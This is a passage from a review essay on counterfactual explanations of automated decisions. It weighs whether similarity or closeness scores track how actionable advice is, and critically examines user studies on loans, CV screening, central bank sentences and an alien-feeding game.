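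Limiting the action set to permitted changes removes impossible advice, such as becoming younger, but it doesn't account for how hard the remaining advice is to follow. Three more years of work is permitted, and it still ranks as the smallest change by word count. A developer can correct the order by adding realistic estimates of difficulty to the action set, but those estimates, rather than closeness, then determine which advice counts as most actionable.

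### An encoder does not know the applicant

Two people could submit identical CVs. One has the certificate but left it off. The other doesn't have it, but left off three years of payroll work for a family firm. In this example, the certificate takes nine months of study for someone starting from nothing.

| Edit | Words changed | Rank by text change | Effort for the certificate holder | Effort for the family-firm worker |
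|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" becomes "five" | 1 | 1 | Three years (rank 2) | A few minutes (rank 1) |
| Add the certificate line | 6 | 2 | A few minutes (rank 1) | Nine months (rank 2) |

Any score calculated from the two versions of the text is the same for both people, so it must give one of them the wrong ranking. A better encoder would not help, because the missing information isn't in the text.

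A decision maker such as an employer could ask people for the information it needs to give them good advice, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this might include details about their health, family and plans to go back to school. They call this an autonomy paradox, since an explanation meant to give people more control would require them to surrender their privacy. People do give such details to lawyers, they note, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in the client's interest. They accept that better-informed explanations could still leave people with more autonomy on balance.

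Showing several edits partly solves this problem, because the certificate holder will recognise the useful one without telling the employer anything. But firms may fear that many explanations would together reveal the model, and if the system chooses edits by closeness, the useful one may not be among them.

A defender can also argue that a similarity score might track typical effort even if it gets particular people wrong, because most people whose CVs state two years' experience have about that much. That could be good enough for comparing two methods over thousands of applicants, but it would be a poor basis for advising any one of them, particularly since people have other goals. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone planning to move to a job with better health insurance, who is unlikely to stay in their current job longer just because a lender's explanation recommends it.

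### One change brings others with it

The experience edit changes one word of the CV and keeps the rest, including the job title "junior payroll clerk". Three years from now the title may have changed too, so the applicant may never have the exact CV that the search found. A promotion might get the applicant accepted with only four years' experience, or the model might count five years in a junior post against them.

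Barocas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a credit model that uses income and length of employment. A refused applicant is told to earn more. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but reduces length of employment, so the applicant may be refused again. Waiting for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise than the explanation specified may be enough. The applicant might also change jobs without learning that length of employment counted.

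The nearest-worlds account faced a similar difficulty. In a case by Pavel Tichý that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Jones always wears his hat when it rains and otherwise wears it at random. Today it is raining and he is wearing it. A dry day with the hat on resembles today more than a dry day without it, yet "if it had not been raining, Jones would have been wearing his hat" sounds false, because he put it on due to the rain. Lewis's fourth priority deals with the case by giving the hat little or no weight. Other philosophers directly model which facts depend on which, and argue that this makes similarity unnecessary. A similarity score for CVs has the same fault as counting the hat, because it favors edits that keep the job title fixed even if the title would change along with the experience.

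Some steps leave everything else unchanged, such as adding a certificate the person already holds. Barocas and colleagues accept that many suggested changes correspond to an obvious action, such as cancelling a credit card to reduce the number of credit lines. Where features change together, a causal model can calculate the consequences, as in Karimi and colleagues' example of salary and savings. The objection is much stronger for facts about a person's life than for the wording of a comment.

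Slow changes carry two more risks. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant who goes slightly past the recommended value is refused again. The employer could also replace the model several times in three years. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that is binding even if the model has since changed. An applicant who already holds the required certificate and can reapply the same day has little need for that protection.

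### A high score may describe the part that stayed the same

If the screening model reads CVs competently and labels them "experienced" or "inexperienced", an edit can flip the label only by changing what the CV says about the applicant's experience. The similarity between the original and edited versions must then come from the rest of the document, such as the schools, the address and the volunteering. A high similarity score may therefore mostly reflect how much of the CV was irrelevant to the decision.

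Edit distance divided by document length makes the same edit look smaller in a longer document. Replacing one word in a 20-word summary gives a distance of 0.05, while replacing the same word in a 400-word CV gives 0.0025. The distance is twenty times smaller, but the change the word describes still takes three years to make. An encoder that averages over tokens would tend to show the same effect, because the changed words make up a smaller share of the average in a longer document.

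Defenders of similarity have a good answer to part of this objection. The score can still rank two edits to the same CV, even if its absolute value means little, because the text around the edits is the same. That text also matters, since an edit that also replaced the applicant's schools would be worse advice and would score lower. This answer supports using similarity to detect needless changes, but it gives much less support to reading 0.97 as a sign that an edit is useful, or to comparing average scores between long and short documents.

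The objection holds only if the model responds to meaning. If a trivial rewording flips the label, the original and edited texts can be highly similar because their meaning is the same. A job applicant who only wants an interview could use that edit immediately, while a developer would take it as evidence of a fault in the model.

### When methods optimise the score

The payroll example suggests that closeness could stop reflecting effort once a program searches for the highest-scoring edit. If changing a quantity barely alters an encoder's output, a search for high similarity would tend to favour number swaps. The similarity score would be least informative about effort for these edits, because changing one number can mean years of work or thousands of pounds.

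*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar et al., 2024) examines a simple case with normally distributed data and a linear regression model. It shows that the usual search, which penalizes distance from the original x, is equivalent to choosing the most probable point under the assumption that counterfactuals are scattered around x, regardless of where real cases lie. With Euclidean distance and ordinary settings, the resulting counterfactuals can all fall in regions with almost no data. In the payroll setting, such a counterfactual would describe an applicant the employer will probably never meet.

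After examining image classifiers, Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close that world is to the actual one.

Williams and colleagues respond by building the distance out of the data. They treat x and the counterfactual x′ as two draws from the same population, with average μ and a correlation between the draws that α controls. At α = 1 the two are identical, and at α = 0 they are independent. Before the desired output enters the calculation, the expected counterfactual is

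μ + α(x − μ)

which lies on the line between the average case and the original. The method can hold a fixed feature such as race at its original value, and it can let a credit score move only as a result of the features that cause it.

A distance based on population data is an improvement because it will treat a CV that pairs five years' experience with a junior clerk's job as unlikely if few such people exist. But the two lenders described by Barocas and colleagues also took their scales from data, and they still disagreed about what a year of work was worth. Population data can show which kinds of applicants are common, but not whether a particular applicant already has a certificate that isn't on the CV. A search for counterfactuals can also exploit weaknesses in the new distance, as it could with the old one.

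The harm from optimising for similarity will depend on how strongly a method optimises for it. TIGTEC, the text method from the previous section, gives its similarity term little weight, so the harm may be small. Requiring plausible text, or evaluating the results with a different measure from the one used in the search, could also limit the harm.

### Which objections need data

A score that takes only the texts as input cannot rank the edits correctly for both of the applicants with identical CVs, however good the encoder, and no data is needed to show this. The objection from symmetry is also conceptual, but it applies when a score has to serve people with different starting points, and it does not show that the score misranks edits for a single person. Researchers would need data on real applicants to find out how often either problem changes the advice.

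The objection about linked features is partly conceptual, because a single example proves that the nearest input can be out of reach. How much it matters in practice depends on how features affect one another in a given domain, which someone has to measure. Any edit that flips a meaning-based label must, by definition, change the relevant meaning, provided the model applies the label correctly. How much the unchanged text inflates a particular encoder's similarity score is an empirical question, which researchers could test by making the same edit in documents of different lengths.

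Only data can show whether closeness loses its link with actionability under optimisation. The main premise in favour of closeness, that smaller changes usually take people less effort, also needs data, because no property of an embedding can establish it.

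## Studies that compare automatic scores with human ratings

Researchers can test whether smaller changes seem easier to act on by scoring a set of counterfactuals with a formula, asking people to rate the same counterfactuals, and checking whether the scores and ratings rise and fall together. They usually summarize the result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the scores and ratings have no straight-line relation.

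The ideal study would correlate semantic similarity with ratings of actionability. None of the five closest studies did this. Two correlated automatic scores with ratings of qualities such as satisfaction and fluency, but their participants did not judge whether anyone could act on a counterfactual. Participants in two others did judge this, but those studies did not measure how close each counterfactual was to the original. In the fifth, participants chose between pairs of explanations.

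### Seven scores against five ratings

The broadest comparison is by Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They trained models on three public datasets to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, sort people into seven obesity levels, and predict heart disease from clinical measurements. They generated all the counterfactuals with one method, which searches for a changed input near both the original and typical members of the desired class. From the results, they picked 85 counterfactuals (30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease) to cover the range of automatic scores.

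The 167 participants came from an online panel. Each saw 12 counterfactuals, laid out as tables with the changed features highlighted, and answered five questions about each on a four-point scale. They rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of answers. Because the five answers were correlated, Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into a single quality score.

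Two of the seven automatic scores measure distance from the original input, one by counting the changed features and one by adding up the sizes of the changes. The rest measure other things:

- the distance to the nearest training examples
- how independent the changed features are of one another
- how confidently the model and a second classifier both assign the new label
- how many of the features that mattered most to the model have changed
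- the "trust score", which compares the changed input's distance from its new class with its distance from the nearest other class

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with rated quality (0.307). The other six scores, including both measures of distance from the original input, had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. The trust score reflects how typical the changed input is of its new class. It doesn't use the original input, so it doesn't measure how much the input changed.

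With 85 counterfactuals, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.3, which makes a strong general link unlikely. For single datasets, Liedeker and colleagues calculated that 25 or 30 counterfactuals gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or larger. They argue that this is acceptable because a score with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use. But a true correlation of 0.4 in one dataset might be useful, and the study could easily have missed it.

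The average ratings also differed little between counterfactuals, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the scale from 1 to 4. The generating method already searches for close and typical examples, so there may have been few very bad ones for a score to detect. Closeness might separate absurd advice from sensible advice but fail to rank the sensible advice, which is what someone choosing among the outputs of a method like this one needs a score to do.

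None of the five questions is about what a person could do. Nobody can make a poisonous mushroom edible by changing its smell, so a participant who is satisfied with an explanation based on such a change is judging how well it describes the model. Liedeker and colleagues list actionability as a topic for future studies and say that current metrics do not capture it.

### Whether people prefer smaller changes

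Some of the correlations were much stronger within single datasets, but their direction differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the scores for the number and size of changes and two other scores correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the scores for important features, independent features and trust correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity.

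That conclusion is right only if they reversed the answer scale before calculating the correlations, which they don't report doing. On their scale, 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", so a low number is a good rating.

| Reported correlation | If they reversed the scale | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: more and larger changes, −0.38 to −0.64 | People preferred smaller edits | People preferred larger edits |
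| Obesity: more of the important features changed, positive | People preferred fuller explanations | People preferred less full explanations |
| All datasets: higher trust score, 0.307 | People preferred typical members of the new class | People preferred less typical ones |

The researchers do not appear to have reversed the ratings before averaging them. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which is the best rating on the original scale but would be the worst on a reversed one. The explanations were short tables with the changes highlighted, so the best rating seems more likely. However, the trust score results suggest that the answers were reversed, because otherwise people would have preferred counterfactuals that were less typical of their new class. The researchers may have reversed the answers for the correlations but not for the averages. Because this is unclear, the paper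 can't support a claim that people prefer either small or large changes.

The coding doesn't affect the size of the correlations or the disagreement between datasets. Some of that disagreement could be due to chance. Seven scores, six ratings (counting the combined one) and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six of these would appear significant at the 5 per cent level even if no score were related to any rating. The strongest mushroom correlation, −0.64, is too large to dismiss as chance.

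Williams and colleagues, who proposed a distance based on population data, showed crowdworkers two explanations at a time and asked which was more "satisfying" and why. The explanations came from three methods. DiCE looks for small changes, FACE picks a real case from the data, and the researchers' own method falls between the two. The researchers expected people to value plausibility most, which would have put FACE first and DiCE last.

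That order did not appear consistently. In 430 comparisons on German credit data, people slightly preferred the researchers' own method to both of the others, but neither difference was significant. In 573 comparisons on income data, people slightly preferred FACE to DiCE, but this difference was not significant either. The only significant result was on synthetic lung cancer data, where people preferred DiCE to FACE (p = 0.014, meaning that if people had no preference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time).

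Three methods and three datasets give nine tests. If the tests were independent and nobody had any preference, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 37 per cent. Each respondent made up to 12 choices, so the 430 comparisons could have come from as few as 36 people.

The written reasons are more informative than the preferences. In the credit survey, respondents gave greater detail as the main reason for 28 choices and fewer changes for only 2. For income, they cited more detail or information, or fewer restrictions, for at least 40 choices and fewer changes for 8. One respondent rejected an explanation because it contained "too few changes" to get someone above $50,000 a year. These reasons cover a small share of all the choices, but they are evidence against the idea that a shorter list of changes is always a better explanation.

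Some respondents seem to have judged the explanations from the lender's point of view. One preferred the more detailed explanation because it gave more information for "a better informed decision of the person in question". A borrower might have to carry out every item on a longer list, but a reader taking the lender's view would not.

In the lung cancer survey, people more often considered what a change would mean for the person. The features include smoking, anxiety, peer pressure and yellow fingers, and one respondent wrote, "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day". Williams and colleagues suggest that people cared more about how unwelcome each change was than about how plausible it was. They think DiCE may have done well because an explanation with few changes is less likely to include one that people would hate. If so, closeness helped here by keeping out unwelcome changes, and a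 score that measured directly how unwelcome each change is would do this more reliably.

### Predicting satisfaction from scores and from other ratings

A closeness score might work badly alone but well in combination with others. To test this, Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of their seven scores in five kinds of statistical model. They used R² to measure how well each model predicted ratings for counterfactuals not used to fit it. R² is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average rating, and negative for one that does worse.

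Most of the models did worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the most successful kind. In the paper's most detailed example, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best random forest reached an R² of 0.33 using three scores. Performance fell with more than three or four scores.

Liedeker and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the scores don't complement each other, but the small sample is a simpler explanation. Each model learned from 20 of the 25 heart disease counterfactuals and made predictions for the other 5. Seven inputs are a lot for 20 examples, and extra inputs can make predictions worse even when they contain useful information. The 0.33 is also the best of 127 attempts, so it probably overstates how well the scores predict human ratings. The experiment shows that the usual metrics aren't an easy substitute for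 asking people, though a larger study might still find a modest combined effect.

Satisfaction is much easier to predict from other human judgements. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 30 scenarios rated by 206 people, of whom 196 passed their checks. One scenario concerns a 31-year-old divorced woman who left education after high school, works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. According to the explanation, she must get a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. This changes only one feature, so it would score well on sparsity, but a degree usually takes years.

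Participants rated their overall satisfaction with each explanation, their trust in it, and its feasibility, consistency, completeness, fairness, complexity and understandability. Feasibility meant that the changes were realistic and that a person could act on them. Trust meant believing that the changes would produce the promised result, and is unrelated to the automatic trust score. Together, the other seven ratings accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

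Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors of satisfaction. With the other ratings held equal, one extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale. The corresponding figure was 0.17 for completeness and close to zero for fairness. When Domnich and colleagues left out feasibility and trust, the remaining ratings still accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

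Making an explanation one point more feasible would not necessarily make people 0.36 points more satisfied, because the same person gave all the ratings for a scenario, and someone who likes an explanation will tend to rate it higher on everything. This seems to have happened, since feasibility, consistency, trust and fairness varied together so closely that Domnich and colleagues describe a general sense of a good or poor explanation. They had also altered some scenarios to widen the range of quality, which makes satisfaction easier to predict than it was in Liedeker's study, where the counterfactuals were similar to one another.

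Even so, the finding makes Liedeker's results somewhat more relevant to actionability. If people's satisfaction with an explanation depends partly on whether they think someone could act on it, a score that tracked actionability well should correlate at least somewhat with satisfaction. Neither distance score did in the pooled data. This evidence is indirect, and it is weakest for the mushrooms, where feasibility hardly applies.

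Domnich's best predictor of satisfaction is itself a human judgement, so it can't replace a user study the way a formula could. Some researchers, however, have trained language models to imitate such judgements. Rating patterns also differed significantly with the raters' experience of machine learning and medical background, but not with their age or education.

### Embedding distance on central bank sentences

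Of these studies, only the one by Dobiczek and colleagues compares a distance between embeddings with human ratings. It used sentences from speeches, minutes and press conferences of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. A classifier labelled each sentence as hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral, and three programs rewrote the sentences to get a different label.

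Polyjuice rewrites a sentence with a language model and has no access to the classifier. PPLM keeps the opening of the sentence and generates a new continuation, steering it towards the desired label. RELITC masks the words that most influenced the classifier's prediction and fills the gaps one at a time.

Native English speakers from an online panel rated the fluency of 300 rewrites, with five ratings for each. Nine central bank employees then rated fluency and plausibility, but they fully covered only five of the original sentences, or 15 rewrites. A plausible rewrite had to resemble real central bank text, express the intended policy stance, and use words that fit the subject.

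If closer rewrites are better, the correlation between distance and ratings should be negative.

| Rating | Correlation with embedding distance | Correlation with edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, online panel | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Fluency, central bank staff | −0.25 | −0.56 |
| Plausibility, central bank staff | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Only the two correlations between edit distance and fluency are statistically significant. The correlation of 0.03, measured on 300 rewrites, is good evidence that this embedding distance had little relation to fluency. The staff ratings cover only about 15 rewrites, too few to show much. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of −0.12 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.6 to 0.4.

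Dobiczek and colleagues also measure embedding distance in an unusual way, using straight-line distance in the classifier's own embedding space rather than a cosine from a general sentence encoder such as MPNet. The classifier labels only about 71 per cent of test sentences correctly, and in the longer thesis version of the study they suggest that its embeddings may be too noisy to separate the labels well. A good sentence encoder might do better on the same rewrites.

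Some correlation between edit distance and fluency is to be expected, because the original sentences were fluent and a program that changes little keeps most of that fluency. PPLM had by far the largest edit distance, and it often stopped mid-sentence because it generates text only up to a fixed length. Raters were instructed to mark down unfinished sentences, so PPLM's rewrites would make the correlation more negative even if edit distance were unrelated to quality within each program's rewrites.

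Dobiczek and colleagues checked this by calculating a separate correlation for each program. The correlations were −0.03, −0.06 and −0.11, and none was significant. (The thesis describes these as correlations with perplexity in one sentence and with edit distance in another, so it is unclear which they are.) They conclude that edit distance can help to compare programs or find outliers, but they found no strong link within any one program's output, and someone choosing among several rewrites from the same program needs that link.

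The averages for the three programs show how much depends on the choice of score. Staff fluency and plausibility are out of 5.

| Program | Embedding distance | Edit distance | Flip rate | Staff fluency | Staff plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 20.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 20.88 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| RELITC | 21.96 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

Polyjuice had both the best embedding distance and the highest plausibility, but its rewrites obtained the requested label only about a third of the time. In more than half of their comments on Polyjuice, staff said its changes were irrelevant, and in some they said the sentiment had not changed at all. A rewrite that leaves the policy stance unchanged may well sound like a central bank, but it doesn't help a speechwriter who wants to sound more dovish.

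Failed rewrites don't explain Polyjuice's low embedding distance. Its successful rewrites had an average distance of 20.35, almost the same as the 20.32 for all its rewrites, and the three programs ranked in the same order when only successful rewrites were counted. This is also evidence against the earlier suggestion that RELITC's embedding distance was large because it flipped more labels.

RELITC had trouble with vocabulary. In the sentence "Market-based measures of inflation compensation remained low", Polyjuice changed "low" to "high", while RELITC changed "compensation" to "unemployment". Each replaced one word, but "inflation unemployment" isn't a meaningful term. Central bank staff noticed mistakes of this kind. In many of their comments, they said that RELITC's rewrites did not differ in tone from the originals, and in three they said that a rewrite might point towards the wrong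 label.

RELITC nevertheless flipped the classifier's prediction 74 per cent of the time, which could help a developer looking for faults. But a speechwriter addressing financial markets needs a change that readers will notice, and neither distance measures that. Dobiczek and colleagues also tried a simple generator based on GPT-4o, which flipped the prediction for 88 per cent of a small set and produced what they considered the best-looking sentences. Its embedding distance on that set was almost the same as those of Polyjuice and PPLM, but human raters did not assess its output.

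### Asking whether a person could act

In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) told participants about a fictional person, Charlie, whom a model had predicted would earn less than $50,000 a year or fail a school course. They then showed participants a counterfactual explanation and asked directly about actionability: whether Charlie could realistically act on the suggestions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

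The researchers compared Wachter and colleagues' nearest-input method with a later method called CARE. CARE is also designed to keep its suggestions similar to real cases, change related features together, and respect limits on what a person can alter. In this study, it could not change gender or race, or lower anyone's age. The comparison is an indirect test of closeness because the nearest-input method searches for almost nothing else.

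The 135 participants rated CARE's suggestions significantly higher on whether Charlie could act on them. CARE also did better on questions about whether the suggestions made sense and explained what needed to change, and 113 preferred it overall.

The design favoured CARE because participants saw five suggestions from CARE and only one from the nearest-input method, so CARE had a better chance of offering at least one that looked realistic. Participants also always saw CARE first. Spreitzer and colleagues chose this order so that the other method would not influence opinions of CARE, but as a result participants rated the single suggestion just after seeing five. The study can't separate the effect of CARE's constraints from the effects of the order and number of suggestions.

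These advantages were the same for both datasets, but participants' ratings differed. The 66 people who read about the school course rated CARE's suggestions as significantly easier to act on. Among the 69 who read about income, ratings of how easy the suggestions were to act on did not differ significantly between the methods, though they slightly favoured the nearest-input method.

Spreitzer and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the income prediction mattered less to participants and that the school data contained more features. The most interesting explanation is that the nearest-input method often changed only age. Charlie had to be younger to pass the course, which is impossible, but older to earn more, which will happen without any effort. A one-year change in age gets the same distance score in either direction, so the score could not have predicted that people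 would respond differently.

Participants who knew about machine learning also rated the nearest-input method's suggestions as more realistic than other participants did. Spreitzer and colleagues think the two groups may have understood the question differently. "Get older" is realistic if the question is whether the change can happen, but much less so if the question is whether Charlie can make it happen.

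## Experiments on what people can do with a counterfactual

Spreitzer and colleagues asked a single question about whether Charlie could act, and their participants may have read it in two ways. The seven-item questionnaire from Singh and colleagues is more specific. They gathered 22 candidate questions, drawing on instruments for judging patient leaflets, management research, medical decisions and online security advice, then cut those that overlapped or did not suit AI. Respondents rate how far the information

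1. is clear and easy to understand
2. helps them understand the reasons for the decision
3. is relevant to their own circumstances
4. is socially appropriate
5. lets them find and correct misunderstandings about their situation
6. lets them identify at least one feasible action
7. lets them break an action into explicit steps

Only the last two statements are about actions. An explanation could score well on the first five without giving its reader any action to take, so Singh and colleagues analyse each statement separately instead of adding them up.

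### Different advice with the same goal

Singh and colleagues tried the questionnaire on three kinds of explanation. A prototype is a typical case from the data. The counterfactual was always the closest input with a different outcome, measured by the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A directive explanation adds actions for reaching a counterfactual found in the same way. If the counterfactual has a higher income, for example, the actions might include taking on extra shifts.

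About half of the 165 crowd workers chose between pairs of explanations without a definition of "actionable". They favoured directives over counterfactuals and counterfactuals over prototypes, both in cases about loans and in cases about employees who might resign.

The directive and the counterfactual aim at the same changed input, so a closeness score for that input is the same for both, yet people found one more actionable than the other. The questionnaire, which the other half of the participants filled in, helps show why. Directives scored significantly higher for explicit steps in both settings, and for giving reasons in the loan setting. The two did not differ significantly on the remaining statements, including the one about a feasible action. One participant assumed that an average person would already know how to improve a credit score.

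People preferred the closest counterfactual to a prototype, meaning a typical approved applicant. This gives some indirect support for closeness, because the prototype cannot be nearer to the refused applicant than the counterfactual is. But Singh and colleagues reused the same prototype across cases, so people may have preferred the counterfactual because the prototype was generic. In the loan setting, where people imagined being the applicant, counterfactuals and prototypes did not differ significantly on feasible action (p = 0.12, with about 40 people). Every counterfactual was the closest available, so the studies provide no evidence of how people would have rated a more distant one.

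Half of the scenarios described favourable decisions, such as an approved loan. Readers have little reason to look for ways to change these decisions.

### Two changes of ten per cent

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had refused them a loan to buy a house. One bank gave no explanation. Two named a cause, either too little income or too little money in the account. The other two advised that the applicant would have a better chance next time with either a monthly income 10 per cent higher or a loan 10 per cent smaller. After each letter, participants rated from 1 to 5 how actionable it was and how attractive the bank was as a place to apply.

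| Letter | Perceived actionability | Attractiveness of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.71 | 2.04 |
| A cause (average of two letters) | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Raise income by 10 per cent | 3.55 | 3.20 |
| Borrow 10 per cent less | 3.94 | 3.00 |

Both pieces of advice change one feature by a tenth, so they are equally close if closeness means the number of features changed or the percentage change. Participants nevertheless rated borrowing less as significantly more actionable. Langer and Valera had expected this, since most people can ask for less money more easily than they can earn more. (They add that 10 per cent may not feel like the same amount in both cases.)

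Langer and Valera had also expected people to react better to the more actionable advice. Instead, participants found the bank that suggested a smaller loan significantly less attractive, and their fairness ratings did not differ significantly. Langer and Valera think that people had imagined needing the full sum for a reason. Two of the three questions about actionability concerned the next loan application, and neither mentioned the house. Asking for a smaller loan helps an applicant get approved but may leave them unable to buy the house.

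Advice did better than a cause alone on every measure. Langer and Valera caution that advice also reveals more about how the system works, so participants may have valued the extra understanding. The comparison also mixes features, because a design error meant that one letter gave the bank balance as the cause instead of the size of the loan.

According to Budde and colleagues, people generally see counterfactual-style explanations as more actionable than lists of important features, especially after a bad outcome, but a counterfactual that does not fit the person's needs may do worse than such a list. Kirfel and Liefgreen make a related claim in the title of their 2021 workshop paper, "Actionability Shapes People's Perceptions of Counterfactual Explanations", which is cited in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022). Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual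 Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, question whether recourse should take the form of counterfactuals at all.

Closeness works better when researchers fit it to the individual. In a study with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues found that preferences closely followed a distance measure whose feature weights came from each participant. Participants also had their own limits on how much change in income or credit score they would accept, and gave feasibility as the reason.

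Ratings also depend on how well the reader can question the advice. In *Show Me How* (2025), people worked through recourse tasks with counterfactual recommendations and a conversational agent. On the first task, 28 participants (82.3 per cent) succeeded, taking two minutes on average. Users with more background knowledge rated the advice as more actionable than novices did. About 65 per cent of these more knowledgeable users checked the advice against visual explanations, compared with 29 per cent of novices. The paper suggests that novices may have relied on the advice too readily.

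### Learning from the closest counterfactual

The strongest evidence in favour of closeness comes from a game in which novices fed aliens (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*). Players acted as zookeepers, starting with ten aliens and choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants to feed them. The pack grew or shrank depending on how good the mixture was.

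Nobody told the players which plants mattered. Growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the aliens also got one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second feeding, the game showed the player's last two choices, each with a choice that would have worked better. The game lasted 12 feedings, and the ten best players earned a bonus.

One group saw the closest mixture that would have given a better result. The other group saw only mixtures that Kuhl and colleagues call computationally plausible, meaning that they appeared in the model's training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more, because real examples should help people work out what the data look like.

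The closest group instead ended with more aliens. The gap was significant in the last two feedings, at 0.69 standard deviations in the eleventh and 1.10 in the twelfth, which is large for a study of this kind. The result is more convincing because it contradicted the researchers' prediction.

The sample was small, however. Of 100 participants, Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 who had rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the other. Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.112). The paper also appears to swap the test statistics for the last two feedings. If they are switched back, the eleventh feeding has a p-value of 0.012, which is not corrected for multiple comparisons. Correcting for 12 feedings would raise it to about 0.14. The difference at the twelfth feeding remains significant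 after the same correction.

Each feeding in the game multiplied the number of aliens in the pack by a factor between 0 and 2, so the final number depended on every earlier choice. A few players who found a good diet early could therefore have raised their group's average considerably. Kuhl and colleagues say the result needs confirmation in larger studies.

Players' opinions did not reflect the difference in performance. The closest group rated the feedback's helpfulness 3.70 on average, and the other group rated it 3.64. The groups also did not differ significantly on whether they said they could use the feedback or thought it would help others. A questionnaire alone would have given no reason to prefer either method.

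The closest group played better, but its members could not reliably say which plants mattered. They judged 2.85 of the five plants correctly on average, compared with 3.21 for the other group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The groups did not differ significantly, but only the other group did significantly better than guessing. This is some evidence against the argument that a small change helps people by isolating what made the difference. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes may instead be easier to take in, or that a near miss may motivate people to try harder. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

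The game measured closeness as the distance between numbers of leaves, without an encoder. Players could make any change they liked, and changing one plant did not affect the others. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that real life is rarely like this. Adding a leaf took one click for any plant, whereas the edits to the payroll applicant's CV required very different amounts of effort. The experiment supports closeness as an aid to learning when all changes are about equally easy, but it did not test whether closer changes are easier.

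### A single value or a range

A search for the closest counterfactual tends to stop just past the line between refusal and approval, so an applicant who tries to make the suggested changes but falls slightly short may be refused again.

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared counterfactuals that give a single value for each feature with counterfactuals that give a range. For one loan applicant, the single-value version gave an income of $854, and the range version gave $412 to $1,013. The model is guaranteed to approve the application if every feature falls within its range.

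Each of the 252 participants saw one version throughout, either a table of numbers, sentences or a chart, and answered 12 questions, with a bonus for accuracy. Some questions asked which change would most likely get an application approved, and others asked whether a new application would pass. The rest described an approved application and asked which feature, if changed slightly, would most likely lead to a refusal.

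People given ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people given single values. The range group did better on all three kinds of question and also rated their own understanding higher (18.33 against 13.49 out of 25). Some of this advantage comes from the extra information in a range, which shows how far a feature can move.

The choice between numbers, sentences and charts had no clear effect on understanding, but people were faster with charts, taking about six minutes compared with about eight for sentences.

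Participants described in written comments how they used the advice. Of the 125 people given single values, 45 judged applications by how close they were to the counterfactual. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that this rule is unreliable, because a nearby application may fail and a distant one may pass. Of the 127 people given ranges, only 14 relied on closeness, while 59 checked whether the values fell inside the ranges and 42 looked for what they called "wiggle room".

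These readers judged how close a new application was to the advice, whereas a closeness score measures how close the advice is to the original application. Choosing the advice closest to the original application tends to leave the applicant the least room to miss it and still be approved. A slightly more distant counterfactual, well inside the approved region, could be safer for someone who cannot hit an exact income or bank balance.

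Participants who understood the advice did not always accept it. Sixty-nine participants were puzzled by the suggested values, particularly when the advice was to borrow more, and a few wondered if the system was "predatory" or "sketchy". VanNostrand and colleagues had included some counterintuitive advice so that people could not rely on their assumptions about lending. They note that such advice can be sound, since a bank may refuse a loan too small to be profitable, but the explanations did not include such reasons.

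An alternative to giving people ranges is to show them several counterfactuals. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which people understood a loan decision better after seeing several than after seeing one.

### Predicting what a model will do

An auditor may only want to predict how the model will behave in other cases, not to change a decision. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation helps an observer make such predictions. Here the counterfactuals are the test cases, and the explanation can take any form.

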